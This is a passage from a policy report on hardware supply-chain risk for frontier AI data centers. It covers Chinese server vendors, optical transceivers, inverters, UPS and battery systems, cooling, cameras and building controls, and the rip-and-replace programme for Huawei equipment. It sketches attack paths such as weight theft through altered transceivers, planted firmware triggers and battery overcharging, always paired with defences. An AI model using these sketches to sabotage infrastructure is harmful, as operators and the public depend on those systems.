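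Inspur's most important American affiliate is Aivres, a California company formerly called Inspur Systems. Court filings describe it as an indirect subsidiary of IEIT, according to IBTimes UK's *Two of NVIDIA's Top US Partners*. Aivres isn't on the Entity List, and NVIDIA names it as a partner. The New York Times' *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips* traced at least $5.6 billion of its exports to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers and equipment with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation used in the GB300 rack. Jordan Nanos of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the newspaper that Aivres had the same servers, employees and offices as Inspur.

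Inspur and Aivres did not respond to the newspaper's questions. NVIDIA said it worked with its partners to ensure that sales complied with export rules. IBTimes UK notes that the trade records don't establish that anyone illegally sent restricted chips to China. The records also don't show whether the servers were safe to use.

Shandong province's majority ownership of Inspur matters more to a buyer than export controls do. A search of the Entity List for Aivres, Inspur's American affiliate, finds nothing, and the Affiliates Rule wouldn't change that because Aivres is American, so the buyer has to look up who owns it. Chinese officials have little direct power over Aivres staff in California, but they can compel Inspur's engineers in Jinan. Unless Aivres can show that someone outside China writes and signs its firmware, a buyer should treat its servers as Inspur servers.

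### Lenovo

Lenovo has a more mixed structure. It is incorporated in Hong Kong and has headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Its largest shareholder, Legend Holdings, owns about a third of it. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state body, owns about 29% of Legend, so the state indirectly owns roughly a tenth of Lenovo. The Chinese government's hold over Lenovo comes more from its power over the company's executives, engineers and factories in China than from that stake.

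Lenovo became a large server maker in 2014, when it bought IBM's x86 server business for about $2.1 billion. X86 servers are the standard type, which use Intel or AMD processors. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, approved the deal that August. Officials had reportedly worried that Chinese spies could get into the servers remotely or during maintenance, and IBM agreed to keep maintaining them on Lenovo's behalf for several years. The committee doesn't publish its reasoning, so outsiders can't tell how thoroughly it addressed that concern.

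After IBM sold its x86 server business to Lenovo, the US Navy looked for replacements for the IBM servers in its Aegis missile-defence ships. The sale gave Lenovo control of future designs, updates and repairs, which is a good reason for the Navy to act. But IBM had already been building x86 servers in Shenzhen, where more than a thousand workers went on strike over the transfer, so the servers could already have been tampered with at the factory when IBM owned the business.

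Lenovo now also builds servers in Monterrey, Mexico, and Üllő, Hungary, as well as in China.

### Lenovo's security record

The best-known complaints about Lenovo concern laptops. In 2014 it sold consumer models with Superfish, an advertising program that intercepted encrypted web connections and left users open to attack. Its chief technology officer admitted that the company had "messed up". In 2015 users found that firmware on some models reinstalled Lenovo software after they wiped the machine. Lenovo stopped this and released a removal tool. In 2022 the security company ESET found that more than 100 laptop models contained code left over from manufacturing that could switch off firmware protections, and Lenovo issued fixes.

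In 2018 Lenovo disclosed a hidden way to log in to data center network switches it had acquired from IBM. Engineers at Nortel, a Canadian company, had added it in 2004 at a customer's request. It remained through three changes of owner until Lenovo found it in an audit and removed it. Buying from an American or Canadian brand would not have protected customers from this backdoor.

The most serious allegation is of tampering. In 2021 Bloomberg reported on court testimony from Lee Chieffalo, who had managed a US Marine network centre in Iraq. He said that many Lenovo laptops sold to the military had an added chip that recorded data and sent it to China. Lenovo said that it hadn't known of the testimony and that the military had never raised such a concern with it. Nobody has publicly produced one of the laptops. Even if the account is true, it doesn't show whether Lenovo, a factory worker or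 someone handling the shipment added the chip.

### Warnings without a ban

In 2006 the State Department kept Lenovo computers off its classified networks after Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman, objected to a purchase of 16,000. *Why Is Lenovo Not Banned In The USA* (Loynds, 2026) describes later warnings. A congressional report claimed that Lenovo laptops were "beaconing", or sending data home. Ordinary software also contacts its maker, so the claim is hard to assess without knowing what the laptops sent. In 2016 an internal Pentagon report warned staff against Lenovo products and suggested that the company might buy American firms to get access to defence secrets.

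Agencies kept buying Lenovo equipment anyway. In 2025 the Pentagon spent $154,880 on eight Lenovo workstations, and that November the America First Policy Institute, a group aligned with President Trump, criticised such purchases. Loynds suggests that Lenovo has avoided a ban because it supplies little critical infrastructure. That may explain the lack of a ban, but it is a poor reason to trust a Lenovo server in a frontier cluster, where it could be as critical as any Huawei switch.

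Some states go further than the federal government. A 2022 Georgia law, for example, bars state contracts with companies that China's government owns or operates. It is doubtful whether the government's minority stake in Lenovo, held through Legend, would count.

Section 889 doesn't name Lenovo, and in September 2026 Loynds still described the company as free of a general US ban. Mondaq's *Department Of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* doesn't mention Lenovo among the notable additions in June 2026, but a defence contractor should check the full list before ordering. An ICTS rule could cover Lenovo if the Commerce Department revived its data center plans.

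### xFusion, or selling a banned company's server unit

American sanctions had cut off Huawei's x86 server business from Intel processors, and in 2021 Huawei sold it to a group led by a company owned by Henan province. The business became xFusion. If the sale was genuine, a ban on Huawei and its affiliates no longer clearly covers xFusion's new products, although a HiSilicon chip inside one could still cause trouble with the FCC.

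The sale need not have immediately changed much else about the tampering risk. The same engineers could keep maintaining the same firmware in China, now for a company backed by a provincial government. A buyer who distrusted Huawei because Beijing could compel its staff has the same reason to distrust xFusion. But a sale to an American owner that moved the firmware work and the signing keys out of China would justify a fresh assessment.

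### A Lenovo server from Hungary or an American one with Chinese boards

Suppose a buyer can choose between a Lenovo server assembled in Hungary or Mexico and an American brand's server assembled in Mexico. A plant in China soldered the chips onto the American server's boards.

A producer-based rule that names Lenovo excludes the Lenovo server and accepts the American brand's. The result of a location-based rule depends on which stages of production it covers. If it covers only final assembly in China, it accepts both servers. If it also covers board work, it excludes the American brand's server, and it excludes the Lenovo server too if its boards came from China. A rule as strict as the FCC's for routers, which counts any major production stage abroad, excludes both.

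| Route | Lenovo, assembled in Hungary or Mexico | American brand, boards from China |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Higher risk; Beijing can put pressure on Lenovo's leaders and its engineers in China | Lower, unless its firmware team is in China |
| Factory | Lower if the boards came from elsewhere; otherwise similar | Higher; a worker could add a chip at L6 |
| Shipment | Depends on the boards' journey | Slightly higher, because the boards leave through Chinese customs |
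| Remote | Higher if engineers in China handle flaw reports | The same test applies |

Tampering by the vendor should count most in the decision because it can still happen after delivery. If a server gets four firmware updates a year for five years, a disloyal vendor has 20 chances to tamper with it. The plant that makes the board has only one chance, and the buyer can X-ray the board before the cold plate is attached. The American vendor's server with inspected boards is therefore the better choice for work that involves a model's weights.

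The answer could change if the buyer can't inspect the boards but can install its own firmware on the Lenovo, whose boards came from Taiwan. If the buyer can't inspect the boards or install its own firmware, both servers are poor choices for sensitive work, and the American label on one of them offers little assurance.

### Who buys these servers

A ban on all four Chinese brands would change little in the largest American clusters, because their owners mostly buy from Taiwanese assemblers and American companies. Smaller developers are more exposed to these brands, because Lenovo and Aivres both build NVIDIA's newest racks and a cloud company short of supply might buy from them. A developer that rents servers should ask the cloud company who made them and who signs the firmware, because a policy on its own purchases won't cover machines it rents.

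These brands matter much more outside the United States. Lenovo has built large European research machines, including the SuperMUC-NG supercomputer near Munich. If a European laboratory replaced Lenovo with Dell, it would be less exposed to the Chinese government and more exposed to the US government, which makes sense only if it worries more about the Chinese government.

In Southeast Asia, Aivres has supplied companies that rent computing to Alibaba and ByteDance. Those customers have less reason to fear tampering by the Chinese state than an American developer renting space in the same building. The US added one of the rental companies, Megaspeed, to the Entity List in November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. Megaspeed now needs licences for American replacement parts as well as new servers, so its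 customers should ask where it will get spares.

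## Checking optical modules, power, cooling, cameras and building controls

Even if a buyer has checked every server, other equipment in the building can still compromise the cluster. Optical transceivers, batteries, coolant pumps and cameras all run firmware, and a developer buying servers may never ask who made these parts. Transceivers are the current test case, because the FCC has spent months considering a ban on new Chinese models.

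### What is inside a transceiver

Most links within a rack are copper, and most between racks are fibre. Copper uses far less power over short distances but blurs fast signals over longer ones, according to Quinn, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk. Each fibre link needs a transceiver at both ends.

When an optical module sends data, a digital signal processor cleans up the electrical signal from the switch, and a laser turns it into light. When the module receives data, a light sensor produces a faint current, an amplifier strengthens it, and the processor reads it. Lenses and filters guide the light, but they can't run code. A microcontroller runs the module's firmware, sets the laser, controls the signal processor and reports to the switch.

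The module maker normally supplies the microcontroller's firmware, so a malicious maker could turn a module off fairly easily. To read the traffic, it would have to replace or subvert the signal processor, which handles all the data and in Chinese modules usually comes from Broadcom or Marvell, both American companies.

Some newer switches have the optical parts soldered a few centimetres from the main chip, or built into the same package. This saves power, but a technician can no longer unplug and replace a suspect module, so a buyer should decide whether it trusts the maker before choosing this design.

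### Could a module steal a model?

Officials reportedly fear that China could use transceivers to steal data, pass malware to the equipment they plug into, or disrupt service. Quinn considers only disruption plausible. Theft is implausible, in Quinn's view, because hyperscalers encrypt traffic before it reaches the module, which then carries only scrambled data. Quinn cites Microsoft's statement that its Azure cloud encrypts traffic by default, both within and between regions.

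That statement comes from Microsoft's documentation on traffic between data centers. It doesn't show that GPUs in the same hall encrypt the traffic they send each other, which is what most of a cluster's modules carry. InfiniBand, a networking standard common in AI clusters, uses keys to control which machines may communicate, but in its standard form it doesn't encrypt the data. Recent Ethernet adapters can encrypt at high speed, and the 2025 Ultra Ethernet specification for AI networks makes encryption optional. Developers rarely disclose whether they use encryption. A buyer should therefore assume that traffic between GPUs is readable until its own engineers confirm otherwise.

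Even then, stealing a model this way would be hard. An 800-gigabit module can pass 100 gigabytes a second, so a one-terabyte model could go through it in ten seconds, but one megabyte of spare memory could store only ten microseconds of that traffic. The module also has no "external management connection", according to the research firm Cignal AI. To get data out, it would have to insert forged messages into the traffic it carries, and a cluster's internal network shouldn't connect to the internet. Modules on links that leave the building are better placed to send data out, but operators are more likely to encrypt those links.

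Quinn's claim that there is no path for theft goes slightly too far. Stealing data through an optical module is possible, but it would require a specially altered signal processor, unencrypted traffic and probably a second compromised device that can send data out of the building. A thief who already controls a second device, such as a server's management controller, has little use for the module.

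Malware is a separate problem. A switch reads each module's memory to learn its make, serial number and temperature. If the software that reads those fields has a flaw, a module could exploit it to run code on the switch. Quinn notes that nobody has documented such an attack through a transceiver. The switch maker can also defend against one with fairly little effort by testing its software with deliberately malformed entries, and the buyer can ask for the results.

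### Shutting the links down

Disruption is much easier for an attacker, because the module only has to stop working. Swarztrauber, a former FCC adviser, argues for a ban in *The Hidden Supply-Chain Risk Inside America's AI Data Centers*, partly because suppliers can update a transceiver's firmware after installation. Bad firmware could weaken or disable the links. But the update normally reaches the module through the switch, which the cluster's owner controls, so Innolight, the largest transceiver maker, can't simply send a command from its headquarters in Suzhou.

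The maker would have to either plant a trigger in advance or persuade the customer to install a bad update. The FCC fears dormant chip logic, which might activate only after a rare event, such as a spike in temperature. Researchers simulated a subtle change of this kind in 2013, and others later built one into a working chip. But a planted trigger is hard to time. One that depends on heat might go off during an ordinary cooling fault, years before a crisis. One that counts operating hours would go off on different days in modules installed in different months. A bad update would give the maker more control over timing, but the customer can test each update on a few modules first.

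If an attacker succeeded, the damage could last for weeks. NVIDIA's parts list for eight racks has about six modules per GPU, and at that ratio a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has roughly 600,000 modules. If two-thirds of them failed at once and each took five minutes to replace, 100 technicians working around the clock would need about two weeks to replace all 400,000, and no operator is likely to have that many spares.

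A saboteur could also make links fail more often than usual without shutting everything down. Some failures are normal. Meta recorded 35 interruptions from network switches and cables in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs. If sabotage doubled that number, engineers might blame a bad batch of parts while the developer lost training time each week.

The best protection is to put modules from different makers on parallel paths between the racks. If one maker's modules fail, the cluster slows but can keep running. The owner should also check that the makers use different microcontroller firmware, since one company may sell modules under another's brand.

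Much of Swarztrauber's case concerns supply, since China could withhold replacements or cut off new modules in a war. He also points to Iranian drones that struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026. Those strikes are evidence that a hostile state may want to disable data centers, but not that it would do so through a transceiver. Divyansh Kaushik of the advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Why is the US planning to ban new Chinese data center models?*, has a better argument for acting early. He wants the supply chain secure "from the get-go", while companies are still building. Choosing another supplier for a new hall is cheaper than replacing every module in an old one.

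### The draft ban, from August to December 2026

Reuters reported on 4 August that the FCC was drafting a ban on new models of Chinese transceivers and hoped to have it in force by the end of the year. Within days, Innolight's shares fell 10% and those of Coherent, an American competitor, rose 17%. On 13 August the Information Technology Industry Council asked the FCC not to list transceivers or their foreign makers.

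Executives from Cisco, the cloud company CoreWeave and the hyperscalers opposing the ban told White House officials that US companies might need up to a decade to comply, according to a later Reuters report in The Standard, *Trump's China data center curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying*. In September, members of Congress from both parties proposed a narrower law that would keep Chinese-made transceivers out of sensitive government systems.

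The FCC had still not formally announced the ban around the beginning of December, according to UDN's *美限制陸光通訊產業陰影下 陸光晶片巨頭年內四度擴產* (2026), a Taiwanese report on a Chinese laser maker's expansion. Steptoe's 25 November list of product categories that the FCC had banned by place of production did not include transceivers. Officials could still shelve the plan.

Chinese companies have about two-thirds of the global transceiver market, according to the research firm Counterpoint. Innolight and Eoptolink are the largest, and both supply American hyperscalers. Tom's Hardware's *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (2026) cites a TrendForce figure of 56%, which is China's share of manufacturing capacity. On either measure, Chinese companies would be hard to replace quickly. The laser maker Lumentum expects demand for optical chips to grow by 85% a year until 2030, and UDN reports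 that leading makers have orders booked into 2028.

Outsiders can't check the industry's ten-year estimate because the companies haven't published their reasoning, and the companies have an interest in a high estimate. American makers are already expanding. Applied Optoelectronics, for example, has announced 400,000 square feet of extra factory space in Texas.

The estimate is easier to believe if the FCC copies its earlier location rules. Under those, a product counts as domestic only if it is made in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of its component cost. Quinn points out that such a rule would not need to mention China. It would also cover modules that American companies make in Southeast Asia, and finding enough US-made modules would take much longer than finding enough non-Chinese ones.

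A rule limited to modules made in China would have the opposite weakness, because Innolight and Eoptolink could move production to their factories in Thailand while engineers in China kept writing the firmware. A rule meant to prevent tampering therefore needs to cover modules based on who makes them as well as where they are made. The FCC's July component rule doesn't cover either company's modules, because it applies only to parts from companies on the Covered List, and neither company is on it. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies does include Innolight, but that restricts only the Pentagon's own purchases.

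Officials are also considering a ban only on modules that carry 3.2 terabits a second, according to Business Standard. Morgan Stanley expects makers to increase production of these in 2028 and customers to install them widely in 2029. The threshold would give American factories time to grow and might avoid a dispute with Beijing, which could restrict the indium phosphide that lasers need. But it would do little to prevent tampering in the meantime, because an 800-gigabit module also has a microcontroller and firmware that its maker could abuse. Even a ban on all new models would leave existing ones on sale. A developer building in 2027 should therefore decide for itself whether to use Chinese modules, rather than wait for the FCC.

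### Chinese inverters and the unexplained radios

An inverter turns direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current that the grid uses. The two largest makers, Huawei and Sungrow, are Chinese. Inverters usually have an internet connection so that the owner or maker can monitor them, change settings and install updates. If a site runs partly on solar power and batteries, a hostile command could cut off that supply and leave the cluster dependent on the grid and backup power.

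In May 2025 Reuters reported that American experts who take apart energy equipment had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. A hidden radio could bypass the owner's firewall. But Reuters's two sources named no manufacturer and gave no count, and nobody has published a technical report on the devices. The US Energy Department said that such features might not be malicious, but that buyers needed to know about them. A maker might, for instance, use one circuit board for every customer and fail to mention a radio that only some of them ordered. China's embassy rejected the claims as a smear.

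The evidence for remote shutdown is better. Reuters also reported that someone in China disabled inverters in the United States and elsewhere in November 2024, which led to a dispute between Deye, a Chinese manufacturer, and Sol-Ark, an American company that sold its products. The incident appears to have been a commercial quarrel, and the shutdown didn't require a secret radio.

The FCC added foreign-made inverters to the Covered List on 28 July 2026. Its notice (FCC, 2026) quotes a government finding that foreign firms could turn inverters off or use them to collect data, and that the United States lacks a secure domestic supply chain. According to Pillsbury (2026), models approved earlier can still receive updates until at least January 2029, so their makers keep the remote access that worries the government.

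### Does the inverter ban cover backup power?

The July definition was broad enough to alarm data center owners. It covered any device that converts direct current into alternating current and has parts for remote communication or monitoring. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS) often fits that description. It keeps servers running on batteries for a few minutes when the grid fails, while generators start. A typical unit converts the grid's alternating current into direct current, charges its batteries, and converts the current back to alternating for the servers.

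On 20 August the FCC narrowed the entry. According to the new notice, FCC (2026), an inverter is now covered only if it meets two conditions:

- its maker intends it to run in parallel with the utility, supply shared loads and sometimes send power back to the grid
- it has, or can accept, a part for remote communication, control or monitoring, whether wired or wireless.

The FCC also exempted inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit. Martin (2026) explains in *Updated Foreign Inverter Ban* that the definition excludes rectifiers, which only turn alternating current into direct current.

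An ordinary data center UPS sends power only to the servers, so it probably falls outside the ban. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, considers such equipment "less likely" to be covered, but advises checking individual models that connect to the utility. Some newer UPS units can sell power back to the grid, and a foreign-made one with a network port could be covered. So could the inverter in a large battery system outside the hall. Steptoe points out that the definition includes inverters that can accept a network card later, so buying an inverter without the card may not avoid the ban.

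The Pentagon justified the change by saying that inverters that can't connect to the grid have only "local impacts". That is a reasonable limit if the aim is to protect the grid, but the owner of a frontier cluster needs to protect the cluster itself, so the exemption isn't evidence that a UPS is safe.

Local failures can also spread. In July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data centers in Northern Virginia disconnected from the grid almost at once after a power line fault, because their protection systems switched them to backup power. The grid survived this accident, but someone who could change the settings on many ordinary uninterruptible power supplies might deliberately cause a larger drop in demand.

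A second measure could cover backup power. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (Executive Order 14420, 2026) allows the energy secretary to block purchases of high-voltage grid equipment from suppliers tied to certain foreign governments. Its equipment list includes battery storage, backup generators and "uninterruptible power supply systems supporting critical infrastructure". But the order defines grid equipment as items used in substations, control rooms or power stations, and it excludes local distribution. It may therefore not cover a UPS next to a server hall, but it may cover some equipment at a cluster with its own power station or high-voltage substation.

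The Energy Department has until 24 December 2026 to publish rules that should clarify this, according to McGuireWoods (2026). Until then, a buyer who orders batteries or transformers should find out who owns each supplier and who can access the equipment remotely. The order also allows the secretary to require owners to isolate, disconnect or replace equipment they have already installed.

### Batteries and UPS units

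Western companies such as Schneider Electric, Vertiv and Eaton make many of the UPS units in American data centers. But China makes well over 80% of the world's batteries and dominates production of the systems that manage them, according to the Atlantic Council. Batteries from allied countries often have Chinese parts too. The battery-management system, unlike the cells, can run code. It controls when the cells charge and disconnect, and detects when they are too hot.

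An attacker who controlled a UPS could cut power to a running hall. The developer would lose any training since the last saved copy of the model, perhaps an hour's work, and some equipment might not restart. Control of the battery-management system could be worse, because the attacker might be able to disable its safety limits and overcharge lithium cells until they caught fire. Well-designed batteries have separate hardware protection against this, and a buyer should check that software can't turn it off.

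In September 2025, a lithium UPS battery accidentally caught fire at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon while workers were moving equipment. More than 600 government services went offline, and some stored data was permanently lost.

A UPS from a Western vendor can still be attacked remotely. In 2022 the security company Armis found flaws in UPS units from APC, a Schneider brand, that let attackers take them over through the internet and install their own firmware. Buyers should keep every UPS off the internet, whoever made it.

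### Cooling units

A coolant distribution unit pumps liquid through the cold plates on the chips and carries the heat to the building's water system. Suppliers include Vertiv, Schneider Electric, the Taiwanese company Delta and the Chinese company Envicool. The unit's controller usually has a network port, through which operators read temperatures and set the pump speed.

A hostile command to a cooling unit could take effect quickly. Suppose a 142-kilowatt rack shares 100 litres of water-based coolant, and the unit stops removing heat while the pumps keep running. The coolant would warm by about a third of a degree a second, or 30 degrees in a minute and a half. If the pumps stopped, the chips would heat up even faster. They would slow down and then shut down, so the likely result is an outage rather than melted GPUs. Repeated small temperature swings might do more lasting damage, because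 they strain solder joints and seals.

Cooling failures can be expensive even without an attacker. In November 2025, a cooling failure at an Illinois data center stopped trading on CME, one of the world's largest futures exchanges, for about ten hours.

Cooling units are fairly easy to protect because they don't need the internet to pump water. If the controller loses its instructions or receives an abnormal one, a simple electrical circuit can run the pumps at full speed. Temperature sensors that aren't connected to the controller can warn staff if the controller's readings are false. With those protections, a Chinese pump poses little tampering risk, although the owner still needs to replace or inspect the controller.

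### Cameras and patrol robots

The two largest camera makers, Hikvision and Dahua, are already subject to US bans. Alternatives are easy to find from companies such as Axis in Sweden and Hanwha in South Korea.

An attacker who controls a security camera can film passwords, equipment labels and guards' routines, turn the camera off while someone walks in, or use it to get into whatever network it shares. The camera can't stop a training run. Cameras from friendly countries can leak footage too. In 2021 hackers broke into Verkada, an American company that stores customers' footage online, and could watch through about 150,000 cameras, including some at Tesla.

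Patrol robots raise the same concerns because they carry cameras and sensors around the hall. The FCC's July decision also covers new foreign-made mobile robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds and have a network connection, sensors and control software. Robots bolted to the floor are exempt.

### Building-management systems

A building-management system connects the chillers, fans, doors and fire alarms to a central screen. The main suppliers are Siemens, Honeywell, Johnson Controls and Schneider Electric, so a ban on Chinese vendors barely affects these systems. They are still among the most useful targets for sabotage because they can affect many machines at once. A saboteur could switch off the chillers, send false temperatures to the control room and lock out the staff who came to investigate.

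Many building controls communicate through a protocol called BACnet. Its older versions don't check who sent a command, so anyone on the network may be able to change a chiller's settings. Installers also often keep a remote login for maintenance, so a hacker who breaks into an installer could gain the same access to all its customers. Johnson Controls, which installs building controls, suffered a ransomware attack in 2023.

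Even a safety system can cause damage. In 2016, a test of the fire-suppression gas at an ING Bank data center in Bucharest was so loud that it damaged hard drives and took services down for about ten hours. Solid-state drives are much less sensitive to noise, but an owner should still check what each automatic system could do if it ran at the wrong time.

### Exclusion or isolation

Instead of excluding equipment and buying from another vendor, an owner can isolate it to limit what a hostile command could reach or do. The owner puts it on a separate network with no route to the internet or the servers, removes the vendor's remote login, and installs manual controls that work even if the software doesn't. Staff test updates, then carry them in by hand.

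Isolating equipment on a separate network protects it from remote attack regardless of who made it, whereas a vendor ban leaves permitted equipment exposed. For example, hackers can still get into a Swedish camera with a default password. But isolation can't stop a trigger planted before delivery, and a hidden radio would bypass the separate network. The buyer can open a sample of inverters and batteries to look for radios, or put the control electronics in a metal enclosure that blocks signals. Listening for transmissions helps less, because a radio can stay silent until someone contacts it.

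Isolation also prevents the vendor from diagnosing a faulty chiller remotely, so the owner needs skilled staff on site at all hours. Those staff will be tempted to plug in a mobile modem, which would undo the isolation. Malware can also reach isolated systems on USB sticks, which is probably how Stuxnet reached Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

| Equipment | Harm (1 = worst) | Ease of isolation (1 = easiest) | Best approach |
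|---|---|---|---|
| Batteries and UPS units | 1 | 4 | Isolate; exclude battery-management systems from distrusted makers |
| Building-management systems | 2 | 3 | Isolate, whoever made them; keep manual controls for cooling and doors |
| Optical transceivers | 3 | 6 | Encrypt traffic, control updates and split links between makers |
| Cooling units | 4 | 2 | Isolate; set the pumps to keep running if control fails |
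| Grid-connected inverters | 5 | 5 | Exclude distrusted makers from new purchases |
| Cameras | 6 | 1 | Exclude distrusted makers, and isolate the rest |

The harm ranking is a judgement that assumes a large cluster with grid power and backup batteries. Batteries come first because a battery fire could destroy a hall, while most of the other attacks would stop it for hours or days. Transceiver failures could stop a cluster for weeks, but an attacker would struggle to trigger them at the right moment. Inverters would rank near the top at a site that gets most of its power from its own solar panels and batteries.

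Transceivers are the hardest to isolate because all the data between racks has to pass through them. Inverters are difficult too, since a grid operator may require a remote link to control how much power they supply. Cameras are easier to isolate because they only have to reach a recorder in the same building.

Price can change which components are worth banning. Replacing 500 cameras at $400 each would cost $200,000, which is trivial for a frontier cluster, so a developer has little reason to keep a distrusted brand even though cameras are easy to isolate. If non-Chinese transceivers cost $100 more each, 600,000 of them would add $60 million, and waiting for scarce modules could cost far more. A developer could start by encrypting traffic between GPUs and buying transceivers from two makers, at least one of them outside China. It could ban Chinese transceivers only on the links around the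 servers that hold its most valuable models.

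## Removing equipment that is already installed

Most bans cover new purchases, so equipment already installed can stay in use for years. The best-documented attempt to clear it out is the US rip-and-replace programme, which pays smaller telecom carriers to remove Huawei and ZTE products. Congress gave each carrier a year from its first payment to finish. Some had still not finished more than four years after the FCC approved their applications.

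### Who gets paid, and for what

A carrier can qualify for reimbursement if it has no more than ten million customers, according to the U.S. Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications*, and carriers with two million or fewer get money first. The carrier must also have obtained the equipment by 30 June 2020. Schools and libraries can qualify if they run their own broadband networks. The only application window so far closed in January 2022, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program* (2026). An AI developer that found Huawei switches in a building it had bought would have to use its own money to remove them.

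The carrier must permanently remove the equipment, replace it with equipment that isn't on the Covered List, and destroy what it removed, so it can't sell a working Huawei radio to a carrier abroad. Once the FCC approves its application, the carrier also can't obtain more covered equipment, even with its own money.

How the carrier should destroy the equipment depends on what the equipment does with data. The FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Announces Best Practices for Equipment Disposal* (2021) recommends a method for each class:

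- If equipment processes and keeps data, like a subscriber database, the carrier should wipe it, destroy it and recycle the remains.
- If it processes data without keeping it, like a radio unit, the carrier should destroy and recycle it.
- If it does neither, like a cable or bracket, the carrier can dismantle and recycle it.

### Checking that the equipment is gone

A carrier must certify whether it has finished within ten days of its deadline. It then has 120 days to claim its costs and another 60 to account for the money. The programme's administrator, Ernst & Young, visits every carrier to confirm that it has destroyed the old equipment, according to the FCC's *Wireline Competition Bureau Reminds Rip-and-Replace Program Recipients of the Necessary Steps* (2026). Most visits happen after the carrier has submitted its claims. The equipment may be gone by then, so the inspectors depend heavily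 on inventories and destruction certificates.

Those records can be wrong. Texas 10, a small carrier, certified that it had disposed of everything, although it had lost some of the equipment and never found it. It paid $10,000 to settle the case (the FCC's *Texas 10, LLC*, 2026). Another carrier paid $11,000 because it couldn't confirm that it had properly destroyed its equipment (Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*). In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 fine for Stealth Communications, which had refused to let inspectors into two sites.

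The final steps in the FCC's notice do not include examining the old equipment for tampering before it is shredded. The programme can therefore show how much Huawei equipment has been removed, but will probably never show whether any of it contained an implant.

### The $3 billion gap

Congress underestimated the cost. The 2020 law required the FCC to warn Congress if $1 billion wasn't enough, and Congress then provided $1.9 billion. Carriers asked for $5.6 billion, which the FCC cut to $4.98 billion after checking their estimates. In July 2022, the FCC could cover only 39.5% of each approved carrier's costs.

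In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion from the Treasury. The FCC must repay it by auctioning radio licences, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). The FCC made its first payments from the loan on 8 May 2025, which gave most carriers until 8 May 2026 to finish.

Dividing $4.98 billion by the programme's 126 main projects gives about $39.5 million each. That is slightly too high, because the total appears to include Level 3, a larger company whose projects aren't among the 126. If $1.9 billion covered 39.5% of the smaller carriers' costs, those costs were at most $4.8 billion, or about $38 million per project. One company can also have several projects, because the application system limited each application to 1,000 locations. Viaero, a Colorado carrier, has 22 applications.

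The final cost could be lower than these estimates. The FCC had approved $1.49 billion in claims by the end of May 2026, but some carriers can keep filing claims into 2027.

### How far the work has got

Carriers had certified 53 of the 126 projects as complete by mid-June 2026, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares this with 13 in December 2025. But the outlet had earlier described those 13 as participants that had started the close-out process, which comes after the physical work. By June, 22 participants had started close-out, so progress was probably slower than a jump from 13 to 53 suggests. The next report to Congress is due in December 2026.

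In March, FCC officials warned that extensions would be "difficult to obtain" (*Enforcement Bureau and Wireline Competition Bureau Joint Enforcement Advisory for Rip-and-Replace Program*, 2026). On 1 May the FCC granted them to 27 companies with 65 projects, just over half the total. Four more companies got extensions in June (Neenan, *FCC Grants Four More Rip and Replace Extensions*, 2026). In September the FCC gave four companies additional time, in one case until March 2027 (Neenan, *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List*, 2026). Fourteen more companies got extensions in October (Mathur-Ashton, *FCC OKs 14 More 'Rip And Replace' Extensions*, 2026).

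| Cause of delay | Carriers reporting it, December 2025 | June 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply | 17% | 35% | Northern Michigan University waited an extra two to three months for tower steel |
| Labour | 9% | 15% | New Wave couldn't find tower crews in central Illinois |
| Weather | 4% | 15% | Copper Valley needs helicopters to reach sites in Alaska |
| Permits | Not given | 11% | Union Telephone waited up to 51 months for some federal or tribal permits |

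The percentages cover only carriers still filing updates, so they may have risen partly because carriers with easier projects had finished and stopped filing. Lack of money was the main problem until 2025, but more than half the projects were unfinished a year after full funding arrived.

The AI industry is slowing the removal of installed equipment. Viaero told the FCC that data centers were buying up the power distribution units it needed, and WorldCell couldn't get servers and switches because of a memory shortage. An AI developer replacing suspect equipment would compete for the same parts.

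### What stayed exposed

The number of finished projects is a poor measure of the remaining risk. At least five of the 27 companies that got extensions in May had already removed all their Huawei and ZTE equipment and were waiting for new parts, reimbursement or a disposal company. Copper Valley had cleared 41 of its 42 sites, and the FCC later moved its deadline from August to December.

Viaero's delay is more worrying because CNN's 2022 report on Huawei equipment near nuclear missile silos discussed its towers. Viaero has promised to remove the last of that equipment by the end of 2026, which would be six and a half years after the FCC's formal finding against Huawei. A programme that ranked sites by the harm an attacker could do would have cleared those towers first, even if fewer projects had been complete by June.

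The programme also pays only for Huawei and ZTE equipment. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2026), a Washington think tank that wants tougher rules, told the FCC that thousands of authorised devices with parts from companies on the Covered List are still installed. A count of devices is little help in judging the danger unless it separates those that can reach sensitive systems from those that can't.

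### Britain's deadlines

Britain allowed more time at the start. When US sanctions undermined its inspection arrangement in 2020, the government gave phone companies until the end of 2027 to remove Huawei from their 5G networks. In October 2022 it turned this into a legal order covering 35 companies, with earlier deadlines for the riskiest equipment:

- 28 January 2023 for sites important to national security
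- 31 October 2023 to reduce Huawei's share of the outer 5G network, such as the masts, to 35%
- 31 December 2023 for the network's core, which controls all the traffic.

The government had first proposed a January 2023 deadline for the core, but postponed it because of the pandemic and supply problems. BT still missed the later deadline because some older 2G and 3G services depended on Huawei equipment.

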